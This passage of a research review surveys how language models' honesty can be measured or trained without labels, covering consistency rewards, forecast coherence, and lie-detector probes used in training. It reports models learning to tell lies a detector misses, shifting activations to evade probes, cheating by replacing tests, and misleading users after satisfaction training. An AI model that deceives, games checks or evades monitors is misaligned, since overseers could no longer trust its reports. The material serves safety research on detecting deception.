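Rahman and colleagues then prepared Llama 3.2 3B for an agreement reward by training it first on 52 billion tokens of math text, then on about 43,500 problems with written reasoning. After this preparation, the majority-vote reward improved its performance on math and on science questions outside the training domain. The reasoning examples alone gave a modest gain, while training on the same problems with the reasoning removed didn't help, even after the math text. But the researchers had kept only reasoning that led to the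 correct answer, so the preparation itself used labels.

He and colleagues use the differences between models as a diagnostic. They count the training steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards from majority voting match the rewards that correct answers would give. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach this point also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with labels. Counting these steps takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training on every model. As defined, the count requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say it does not, so a developer without any would need some substitute.

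### Do more consistent forecasts become more accurate?

Forecasting allows a different test, because researchers can measure how well a model's probabilities fit together and later compare them with what happened. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, also measure inconsistency by guaranteed profit, with the stated probabilities as prices for bets. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 when the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, the guaranteed profit is

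$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The measure is the profit a bettor can guarantee by choosing the stakes, even under the worst outcome. This profit is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the forecasts, so the measure covers every consistency rule for those events.

In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges for a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the combined range. The parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who stakes a third of a dollar on each part and a third against the whole makes about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

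Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar staked. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. The same model's forecasts became less coherent when the prompt included a relevant news headline or told the model to start by counting past returns in each range.

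Paleka and colleagues had found similar correlations between consistency and accuracy, and noted that better models may simply be better at both. That isn't the whole explanation, since their combined consistency score correlated more strongly with accuracy than a test of general knowledge did (0.85 versus 0.55 on questions from forecasting websites).

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't show that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to fit one another, accuracy didn't reliably improve, even with up to four rounds of adjustment.

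Correcting an inconsistency always helps in one sense. In the earlier example, the forecasts were a 50% chance that a candidate wins and a 70% chance that someone else does. The second forecast implies a 30% chance for the candidate, so a natural correction is to average 50% and 30%, which gives the candidate 40% and someone else 60%.

| Outcome | Squared errors before | Total before | Squared errors after | Total after |
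|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins | 0.25 + 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Someone else wins | 0.25 + 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 | 0.32 |

The total error falls by 0.02 either way. But the guarantee covers only the two forecasts together, so the error on one question can still rise. If the candidate wins, the error on the original question rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The guaranteed gain is also small. It averages 0.01 per question even for this large inconsistency, and would be 0.0001 if the two probabilities added up to 1.02 instead of 1.20.

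Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more reliably than the reverse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, reinforcement learning on real outcomes reduced guaranteed profits by 15% overall, even though negation violations rose. This makes sense because accurate probabilities have to be consistent, but a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still far from accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

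In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty. He stresses that this should complement other training signals, since a coherent model could still have terrible beliefs and goals. His survey cites several studies in which training made models more coherent.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a related loss that compares a model's short-horizon predictions with its long-horizon ones. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a small loss makes the model's beliefs approximately a martingale, meaning that its current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make later. This stabilizes the beliefs but doesn't make them true, since a forecaster who says 70% regardless of the evidence satisfies the condition exactly.

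### What carries over to honesty

None of these training experiments tests whether a model's answers are supported by its own information. The sharpening result still applies, because it depends only on how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a coding model that skipped some tests is asked whether it ran them all, and it falsely answers "Yes" 60% of the time and correctly answers "No" 40% of the time. An agreement reward would raise the rate of the false answer to 80%, 92% and 97%, as in the math example, and the model would look very consistent.

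The early gains in math are less likely to carry over to honesty. Voting helps in math largely because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but a model with a reason to lie may tell the same lie every time. Questions about honesty also often have only two possible answers, so every wrong vote goes to the same one. A model that answers "Yes" to everything would also be harder to notice than one that answers "1" to every math problem.

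Rahman and colleagues come closer to measuring honesty by checking whether a solution's written steps support its final answer. In math, Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't justify them, so a right answer can come with a misleading explanation. But these models were trained with correct labels. Another model judged the written text, which doesn't show what the Llama models represented internally.

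The forecasting measures have a similar limit. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs. A model that internally represents a 30% chance of rain but always reports 60% for rain and 40% for no rain is perfectly coherent.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a kind of consistency that is closer to honesty, by checking whether a model's description of itself predicts its behavior. If a model describes itself as refusing certain requests but complies with them, training can change either the behavior or the description. Either change makes the description more accurate, and the reward doesn't favor one over the other. But a model could also become easier to describe by behaving more uniformly. For example, a model that refused every request and described itself that way would be perfectly consistent.

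## Does training with a lie detector make a model honest or evasive?

Training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to tell lies that the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) got both results from the same dataset by varying the detector and the training method.

Their detector was a probe fitted with labels, so the experiment doesn't test a label-free signal. It is still the closest controlled evidence on what happens when developers train with a signal taken from activations. A CCS probe is also a linear function of activations, so training could exploit its mistakes in the same way. Unlike the math experiments, this one measured lying. A label-free probe would probably give less favorable results, since CCS was 12.5 points less accurate than labeled probes in Burns and colleagues' tests.

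### Experts, ordinary labelers and a detector

The dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response to a prompt that contains background facts and a question. In one example, the background facts include an internal log of an app recommending age-inappropriate content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A response counts as deceptive if it contradicts the background facts. Because those facts are in the prompt, the experiment tests honesty more than knowledge.

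Cundy and Gleave assume that experts can recognize lies but cost a lot, while ordinary labelers prefer a lie to the truth if nobody warns them. The training procedure works as follows:

1. Experts label 5% of the examples. Developers use these to fit a linear detector, which takes the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in a middle layer at the end of a response.
2. The detector checks the responses in another 58,500 examples. An expert reviews any response it flags, and ordinary labelers judge the rest.
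3. The model trains on the labelers' choices.

The remaining 5% of examples were for testing. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

No people did the labeling in step 2. A formula simulated their choices, using a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie:

$$P(\text{labeler prefers the lie})=\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

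An undetected lie therefore wins about 73% of the time. The formula gives about 12% for a detected lie, but the paper's figure is 5%, which would require a gap of three points instead of two.

### When does lying pay?

If the detector catches a share $d$ of all lies, the average lie earns

$$2(1-d)-d=2-3d.$$

This is more than the 1 point for the truth only if $d$ is below one third. The threshold is similar if we count the labelers' choices instead of the rewards. Labelers prefer lies more than half the time only if $d$ is below 38%, or below 34% if caught lies win 5% of the time.

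The detector's true positive rate ranged from about 35% to 99.8%, so a model that couldn't tell which lies would be caught should have learned honesty at nearly every setting. But deception took over at true positive rates far above one third. The models must have learned which lies go uncaught. A model that tells only those lies earns 2 points for each one, however rare they are.

The reward model, which scores the model's answers during training, doesn't need to recognize uncaught lies perfectly. In one variant of the experiment, at a true positive rate of about 60%, it recognized about 70% of uncaught lies and 80% of caught ones. Out of 100 lies, it would then recognize 28 of the 40 uncaught ones. If it also mistook 12 of the 60 caught lies for uncaught ones, it would classify 40 lies as uncaught, 28 of them (70%) correctly. An uncaught lie earns 2 points and a caught one loses 1, so a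 model that tells only lies from this group earns 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.2 for a random lie.

### Honest models and evasive ones

Cundy and Gleave compared on-policy and off-policy training. In on-policy training, the model writes eight answers to each question and learns from the reward model's scores. In off-policy training, the model learns directly from stored pairs of responses, and its own answers are never scored. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

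| Training | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, the deception rate jumped above 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. The exact threshold is uncertain because the paper also gives it as about 70% and, in an appendix, about 60%. With off-policy training, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse but stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

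The original Llama model already gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, often because the prompt said someone was forcing the assistant to lie. Off-policy training therefore mostly avoided making the model worse. The largest improvement in the table came from on-policy training with a very good detector, which suggests exploration helps when the detector misses few lies.

The deceptive on-policy models nearly always evaded the detector used in their training, but a yes-or-no flag doesn't show how high each response scored. Many lies from the model in the second row scored just below the threshold for a flag, yet well above typical truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

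### Exploration, accuracy and the penalty for drifting

On-policy training lets a model try several versions of a lie and reinforces whichever scores best. Off-policy training shows it only one fixed lie per question, so it mostly learns how often labelers prefer lies overall. If the detector catches 82% of lies, labelers prefer the lie about 23% of the time. The off-policy model in the table lied 15% of the time. This supports Cundy and Gleave's view that exploration explains the difference between the two methods. But only the on-policy method used a separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

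A more accurate detector lowers the average reward for a lie and leaves fewer uncaught lies to learn from. Of 58,500 lies, about 25,000 go uncaught at a true positive rate of 57%, compared with about 2,900 at 95%. In the variant described above, the reward model recognized 55% of uncaught lies when the detector caught 70% of all lies, and 35% when it caught 88%. Between the same two settings, the trained model's deception rate fell from about 90% to 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest change in the reward model could explain so large a change in behavior.

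One possible explanation is that lying is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of the lies the reward model picks are uncaught. At 70% detection, the reward model picks 16.5 uncaught lies out of every 100 lies. Lying is still worthwhile if it also picks up to 8 caught lies by mistake, or about 12% of all caught lies. At 88% detection, it picks only 4.2 uncaught lies, so lying is worthwhile only if it mistakes fewer than about 2.4% of caught lies for uncaught ones. A small drop in the reward model's accuracy can therefore make lying a losing strategy.

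By the same reasoning, a better reward model is dangerous. When the reward model learned from the exact rewards instead of the labelers' noisy choices, the trained models stayed deceptive up to a true positive rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% in the standard version. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed, but they seem to make lies easier to detect. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion.

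KL regularization reduced deception by keeping the model close to a reference model that seldom lied, a version of Llama fine-tuned on the responses that labelers preferred. When the lie detector's true positive rate was around 70%, strengthening the penalty reduced deception toward zero, while weakening it below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Those answers also became formulaic. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the true positive rate was around 90% or when training was off-policy.

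The usual formula for the ideal solution, which multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, shows how sensitive the outcome can be. Suppose the reference model tells one undetected lie for every 100 truthful answers, and the reward model scores that lie one point higher than a truthful answer. The table shows how many lies the trained model would tell for each truthful answer.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Factor favoring the lie, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Lies per truthful answer |
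|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 |

According to this calculation, Cundy and Gleave's default of 0.1 wouldn't keep a model honest if the reward model recognized successful lies and training ran to completion. Some of the honest models may therefore have been honest only because training hadn't yet produced the lies that would be rewarded.

### What developers should do, and what it costs

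Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90%, off-policy training, strong regularization toward a trusted honest model, and monitors that play no part in the labeling. Their detector could meet the first condition, since it caught about 91% of lies while flagging only 1% of truthful responses.

This would be much harder with a label-free detector. CCS reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on malicious computer commands. At that AUROC, if the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of lies would mean flagging about 63% of truthful responses. An expert would have to review most of the data, which defeats the purpose of the detector.

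Developers could save money by treating every flagged response as a lie without asking an expert. At a true positive rate of 80%, this would avoid 48,600 reviews. In an early test, this shortcut worked about as well as the original procedure for moderately accurate detectors. But deception rose again at true positive rates above 90%, where the detector also flagged many truthful responses, which the training then penalized.

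The other recommendations also have drawbacks. On-policy training usually produces more capable models, so developers have a reason to keep using it. Developers also tend to use weaker KL penalties when training reasoning models, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether strong penalties are practical for the largest models.

Keeping some monitors out of training preserves them as an independent test. In the 2026 post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behavior but forbid training on its activations. The strongest objection he considers is that training on activations may work poorly and still make lie detectors unreliable as a test. Holding back a second detector helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the detector used in training.

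### How far the experiment goes

All of these results come from one artificial dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are old by today's standards. Deception showed no clear trend with model size. The simulated labelers followed a fixed rule based only on lies, whereas real labelers also care whether an answer is useful. The detector's task was also easy because the examples used to fit it came from the same source as the training data.

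The most important limitation is that the detector always used the original model's activations, even when scoring the trained model's answers. The experiment therefore shows how outputs can shift toward a detector's mistakes, but not whether training would also change the representations a detector depends on. A monitor for a deployed model would more naturally use that model's own activations.

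### Using a probe as a penalty or reward

Several other experiments used probes to discourage specific behaviors, and most reportedly succeeded. Their probes also relied on labels, and few of the behaviors involved deliberate lying.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a probe to detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They subtracted its score $S$ from the ordinary reward $R$:

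$$\hat R=R-\lambda S.$$

The probe used the reward model's activations, and $\lambda$ was set so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward. A language model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the highest-scoring one was kept. The user said they liked the poem in some prompts and disliked it in others. A model that isn't sycophantic should be about equally positive either way.

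As the number of samples grew, choosing by the ordinary reward made the comments more sycophantic, while choosing by the adjusted reward made them less so. GPT-4 judged how positive the comments were, so the improvement wasn't just a better probe score. But the language model's weights stayed fixed, and choosing the best of 32 samples puts much less pressure on a probe than training does.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, updated the weights, but with off-policy training. They had a small Gemma model write five replies to each toxic comment, then trained it to prefer the reply a toxicity probe scored lowest over the one scored highest. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when they trained on an ordinary text classifier's scores instead. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.977 afterwards.

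These figures come from a single run and 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the result fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that off-policy training rarely leads to evasion. Toxicity is also easier to check than honesty, because it is visible in the text.

In on-policy training, the developer can score each answer with a frozen copy of the original model, as Cundy and Gleave did for their labels. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reduce hallucinations, or made-up facts. They trained probes to predict the verdicts of a larger model with web search. When a probe flagged a claim by Gemma 3 12B as possibly made up, they asked Gemma to keep, retract or correct it, and used other probes to reward good retractions and corrections.

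The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer mistakes. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, even the untrained model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply learned to say less.

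The probes also ranked corrections about equally well when they used the trained model's activations. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier than evading the probe, though they say this might change with more training. Their experiment measures correctness, and a model that makes up fewer facts isn't necessarily less willing to lie.

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used a frozen copy to discourage padded reasoning, in which a model keeps deliberating in writing after it could already give the right answer. Solutions with high probe scores earned no reward. The share of padded solutions fell from 27% to 8% on a set of programming problems. A separate judge that never saw the probe scores rated 73% of the solutions as faithful, up from 49%. The probe still separated padded from unpadded reasoning perfectly after training.

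The final model solved 18.3% of those problems, compared with 21.4% without the probe, although its best result during training was higher. Padding also isn't lying, and the reward for correct answers gave the model no reason to keep padding. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, by contrast, a successful lie earned more reward than telling the truth. A probe is probably much safer as a training signal when the rest of the reward doesn't favor the behavior the probe penalizes.

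### Scoring a model with its own activations

Using the trained model's own activations adds another way to lower the penalty. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two. Let $c_\theta(y)$ be the probe's penalty for an answer $y$ from a model with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability of that answer. In simplified form, the gradient of the average penalty is

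$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[c_\theta(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[c_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes which answers the model gives}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta c_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes the score of the same answer}}.$$

Suppose a lie has a penalty of 0.9 and the truth 0.1. The first term lowers the average penalty by making the lie less common. The second can lower it by changing the activations until the same lie also has a penalty of 0.1. With a frozen copy, the second term is always zero. Developers who use the current model's activations can leave that term out of each update, but the activations may still change as a side effect.

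Fel and colleagues reduced sycophancy, harmful answers and reward hacking by training models with up to 32 billion parameters. The original probes remained largely reliable when the researchers left out the second term. Including it made the original reward-hacking detector much worse, even in models that had stopped hacking, so a failing detector doesn't prove that the model still misbehaves. In the tests on harmful answers, models trained with a signal from a frozen copy were less harmful than those trained with probes that the researchers kept updating, and just as useful.

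In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had less success using the trained model's own activations. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the tests, and penalized solutions that a probe flagged. Most runs still ended in cheating. At first the model cheated in ways the probe already missed. Later its activations changed so that the probe's scores fell, even though the training used the probe only as an ordinary penalty. They also cite earlier studies in which models trained against probes learned to evade them.

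The two sets of results differ on how safe it is to leave out the second term. They came from different models, tasks and probes, so it isn't clear which of these explains the discrepancy. Leaving the term out seems to make spoiling a probe less likely, but still possible.

### Why random mistakes do less harm

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and flipping some of them at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Because the simulated monitors' mistakes were random, the model had no pattern to learn and could not improve its odds of cheating undetected. With 90% accuracy, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

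The same reasoning suggests random checks as an alternative to Cundy and Gleave's detector. Their procedure needs about 54,600 expert reviews for 120,000 responses if half of the responses are lies and the detector catches 80% of those. Using the same number of reviews on randomly chosen responses would catch 45.5% of lies, so the average lie would score 2 − 3 × 0.455 ≈ 0.64 points, less than a truthful response. (The paper reports −0.29, but its formula gives 0.64.) The detector catches more lies, but a model can't reduce the chance of a random check by rewording a lie.

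Random checks require too many reviews when lies are rare. If only 10% of responses are lies, a detector that requires fewer reviews, about 18,000 in total, still catches 80% of them. The same number of random reviews would catch 15% of lies, and a lie would earn about 1.55 points on average. Developers would then need the detector, despite the risk that the model learns the detector's mistakes.

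Better design can reduce that risk. Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold for flagging answers, used easier problems, and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. They tested this on medical questions where the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Sycophancy was 22.4 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training, about the level of a model trained without that partial credit. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

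The same changes reduced hallucinated facts in biographies by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in the data used to fit it, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model trained. A developer who wants a true positive rate above 90% therefore has to keep measuring it on the model's new answers, which requires labels.

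## Do truth signals survive training that was not aimed at them?

Developers rarely put a lie detector in the reward, but ordinary training can still change what a model says and how its activations represent truth. A probe can therefore stop working even if nobody trained the model to evade it. In most of the experiments below, the right answer could still be read from the activations after training. When probes failed, it was often because the examples used to fit them didn't separate truth from something else.

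### What ordinary training changes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants and could see a table of product features, while users saw only the prices. When the table didn't say whether the cheapest product had the feature a user wanted, the share of responses claiming that it did rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the table showed that the feature was missing or wrong, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

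The models' beliefs seem to have changed much less than their claims. To estimate a belief, Liang and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability $p$ that the model gave to the statement being true. They then compared $p$ with what the model actually told the user, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

$$1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is 0.05. If it asserts the first three, the index rises to 0.27. A model that asserts only the two statements it disbelieves also gets 0.05, but its correlation is negative, so the sign is needed to tell a sincere model from a systematic liar.

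Computing the index doesn't require the correct answers, which makes it a label-free signal of honesty. Its weakness is that the estimate of the model's belief is also an output of the model, so training could distort it too.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It defined a model's truth direction as the difference between the model's average activations on true statements and on false ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, this direction was very similar before and after post-training, and the base model's direction could still shift the assistant's judgments of what is true. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more.

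Their statements were simple, such as which country a city is in. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a larger change for sycophantic lies, where a model drops its original answer to a science question and adopts the user's. They fitted probes to labeled statements about facts, definitions, logic and fiction, then tested them on these lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

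The chat models still encoded the distinction, however. A probe fitted to all kinds of truth together, including labeled sycophantic lies, did well on every kind. The two studies are therefore compatible. Post-training seems to leave the direction for plain facts mostly in place but move sycophantic lies away from it, so a probe fitted only to plain facts misses more of those lies.

A probe can also keep working when the representation changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests. Later training rotated the relevant direction by 17° to 35°, but the unchanged probes' AUROC moved by less than 0.03 on the main test set.

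### Quirky models

The Quirky Models benchmark tests whether a probe can recover the right answer when a model gives a wrong one. It has 12 tasks, each with a model fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when the name is "Alice". Researchers fit a probe on the Alice prompts and test it on the Bob prompts. In the harder version, they fit it only on easy Alice questions and test it on difficult Bob questions. This resembles the situation of a developer who can check easy, honest answers but needs the probe for hard, dishonest ones.

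In the original experiments, the best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which uses labels. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC were 0.95 for Alice and 0.15 for Bob, closing 89% of the gap would raise Bob's to about 0.86. The method recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. Probes worked best in the middle layers, where they usually tracked the model's knowledge regardless of its output. A separate method, which flags answers when the model's internal activity looks abnormal, detected untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.95.

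The research group EleutherAI used the benchmark to compare label-free and labeled ways of fitting a probe. Its method looks for the direction $w$ of length one that maximizes

$$w^\top\left(\alpha A_{\text{var}}+\beta A_{\text{inv}}+\gamma A_{\text{neg}}+\sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right)w.$$

The first term favors directions along which the activations vary a lot. The second favors giving paraphrases of a statement the same score, and the third favors giving the two halves of a contrast pair opposite scores. The last term uses labels and favors directions that separate true statements from false ones. Setting equal weights on the first and third terms and zero on the others gives the top-principal-component method that Burns and colleagues had compared with CCS.

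The table gives the AUROC on Bob's hard questions, averaged over all layers.

| Terms used | Labels used to find the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, without negation consistency (best settings) | Optional | 0.648 |
| Supervision only | Yes | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation consistency | No | 0.611 |

The differences are small, and EleutherAI considered the project largely unsuccessful. The group had first compared the methods at the earliest informative layer, which is the first where a probe gets 95% of its best margin over guessing on Alice's prompts. For example, if the best AUROC in any layer were 0.90, this would be the first layer to reach 0.88. Nearly every combination that included the variance term did about equally well at that layer, so the group added averages over all layers to better compare the methods.

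Averaged over all layers, negation consistency made EleutherAI's probes worse. Schouten and Bloem found the opposite when they read activations at the period after the answer, where adding consistency corrected probes that had gone wrong with variance alone. EleutherAI read activations at the answer itself, where Schouten and Bloem had also found that the variance-based method usually did well. A drawback of reading at the answer in this benchmark is that fine-tuning had trained the models to produce an answer after the prompt, not to process one already there.

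EleutherAI used labeled examples to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true", even for the label-free probes, and it fitted all the probes on prompts where it knew the model was truthful.

### Two labels that agree until the model lies

When a probe is fitted only where the model is truthful, its fit doesn't show whether it predicts the right answer or the answer the model will give, because the two are the same on Alice's prompts. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this problem in a simple game.

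The prompt told a model whether a secret bit was 0 or 1, and a user who was either an ally or a rival asked for the bit. During reinforcement learning, the model gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 point for lying to one. It gained 1.5 points for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. The model answered with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changed every round, so a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the letter.

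| User | Secret bit | Answer that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the two ally rows, the labels for "truth" and "rewarded answer" are identical. Fitting a probe to one is the same computation as fitting it to the other, and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In the rival rows the two labels are opposites, so for any probe fitted on allies,

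$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{rewarded answer}}=1.$$

A probe that follows the rewarded answer will score very poorly as a truth detector on rivals, even if the model still represents the truth well.

Gemma 2 9B learned to lie to rivals every time. At its last layer, a truth probe fitted only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals, with the secret bit as the label, reached 1.000 in all three. In similarly trained Llama and Qwen models, the ally-only probe scored 0.056 and 0.023, and the mixed probe again scored 1.000.

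A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.006 means that this probe ranks the rival cases almost perfectly in reverse. The score alone doesn't show that training taught the model to hide the truth. Flipping the probe would raise its score on rivals to 0.994, but it still wouldn't be a usable truth probe because it would then be wrong about allies. The mixed probe had found a different direction from this one.

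The mixed probes were also trained on roughly 700 examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare the two with equal amounts of data. The results therefore show that the bit could still be read, but not how much of the improvement came from including rivals.

Aliasing doesn't determine which of the two labels a probe will follow. Llama and Mistral models that learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit, had ally-only scores of 0.815 and 0.969. When the ally-only probe was reversed at the last layer, it had usually tracked the truth perfectly in some earlier layer. This fits the results on quirky models, where the middle layers were the most reliable. A developer might therefore read the middle layers, but would need labeled lies to check that choice for a particular model.

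Refitting probes can cause a similar confusion. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 prompts for the game without changing its weights. Probes refitted on the ally cases for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, as if some prompts had inverted the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, fitted under another prompt and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had been perfect on held-out ally cases. A developer who refits a probe after each round of training could easily mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

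A newly fitted probe sometimes works better than a frozen one. Jayabahu also made a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit. For example, the prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. A mixed probe from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000.

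The original game has a serious weakness. Its prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes. The second version addresses this by making the model infer the bit. The stated bit was readable by layer 4. In one Gemma model, the inferred bit was unreadable through layer 16 and became fully readable only later, which suggests that the probe was picking up the result of a computation. But no model lied reliably in the second version, and three attempts to train one to do so failed. The strongest result therefore comes from the original game, which is least like a model concealing its own conclusions.

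Reading a truth signal from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the lying Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Ying and colleagues likewise found that directions specific to one kind of truth changed a model's answers more effectively than the direction that worked across all kinds. What the best truth probes read therefore still doesn't meet Levinstein and Herrmann's condition that a belief must play a role in what the model does.

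### Models trained to censor

Quirky models and the secret-bit game are artificial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models that were already dishonest. Chinese developers train their open models to censor topics such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false claims or refuse to answer, but occasionally answer correctly.

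The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They used 10 to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them. For an answer key, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these topics, and had another model check them.

The censored models could state many more facts than they usually did. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller of their two models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, to be honest about unrelated subjects. The model answered each question ten times, and the share of facts that it got right more often than wrong rose from 26% to 73%. The new training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have contained the facts. Even fine-tuning on ordinary chat data made the answers somewhat more truthful, so training that isn't aimed at honesty can increase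 it.

They then tested ways to detect the false answers. In the simplest, a censored model judged one of its own answers as if another model had written it. In the second, which they call confession, they asked the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased. The third was a linear probe fitted on other data. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. This is the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of truthful answers not flagged, so guessing scores 50.

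| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judging its own answer as another model's | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| Confession | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| Probe from other data | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 91.8 | 96.3 |

Both models judged their own answers well, even though they had produced the falsehoods themselves. The ceiling in the last row is slightly generous because GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the facts. How the question was asked mattered a great deal. When asked to confess, the smaller model admitted to errors more often after truthful answers (51.6%) than after false ones (20.5%).

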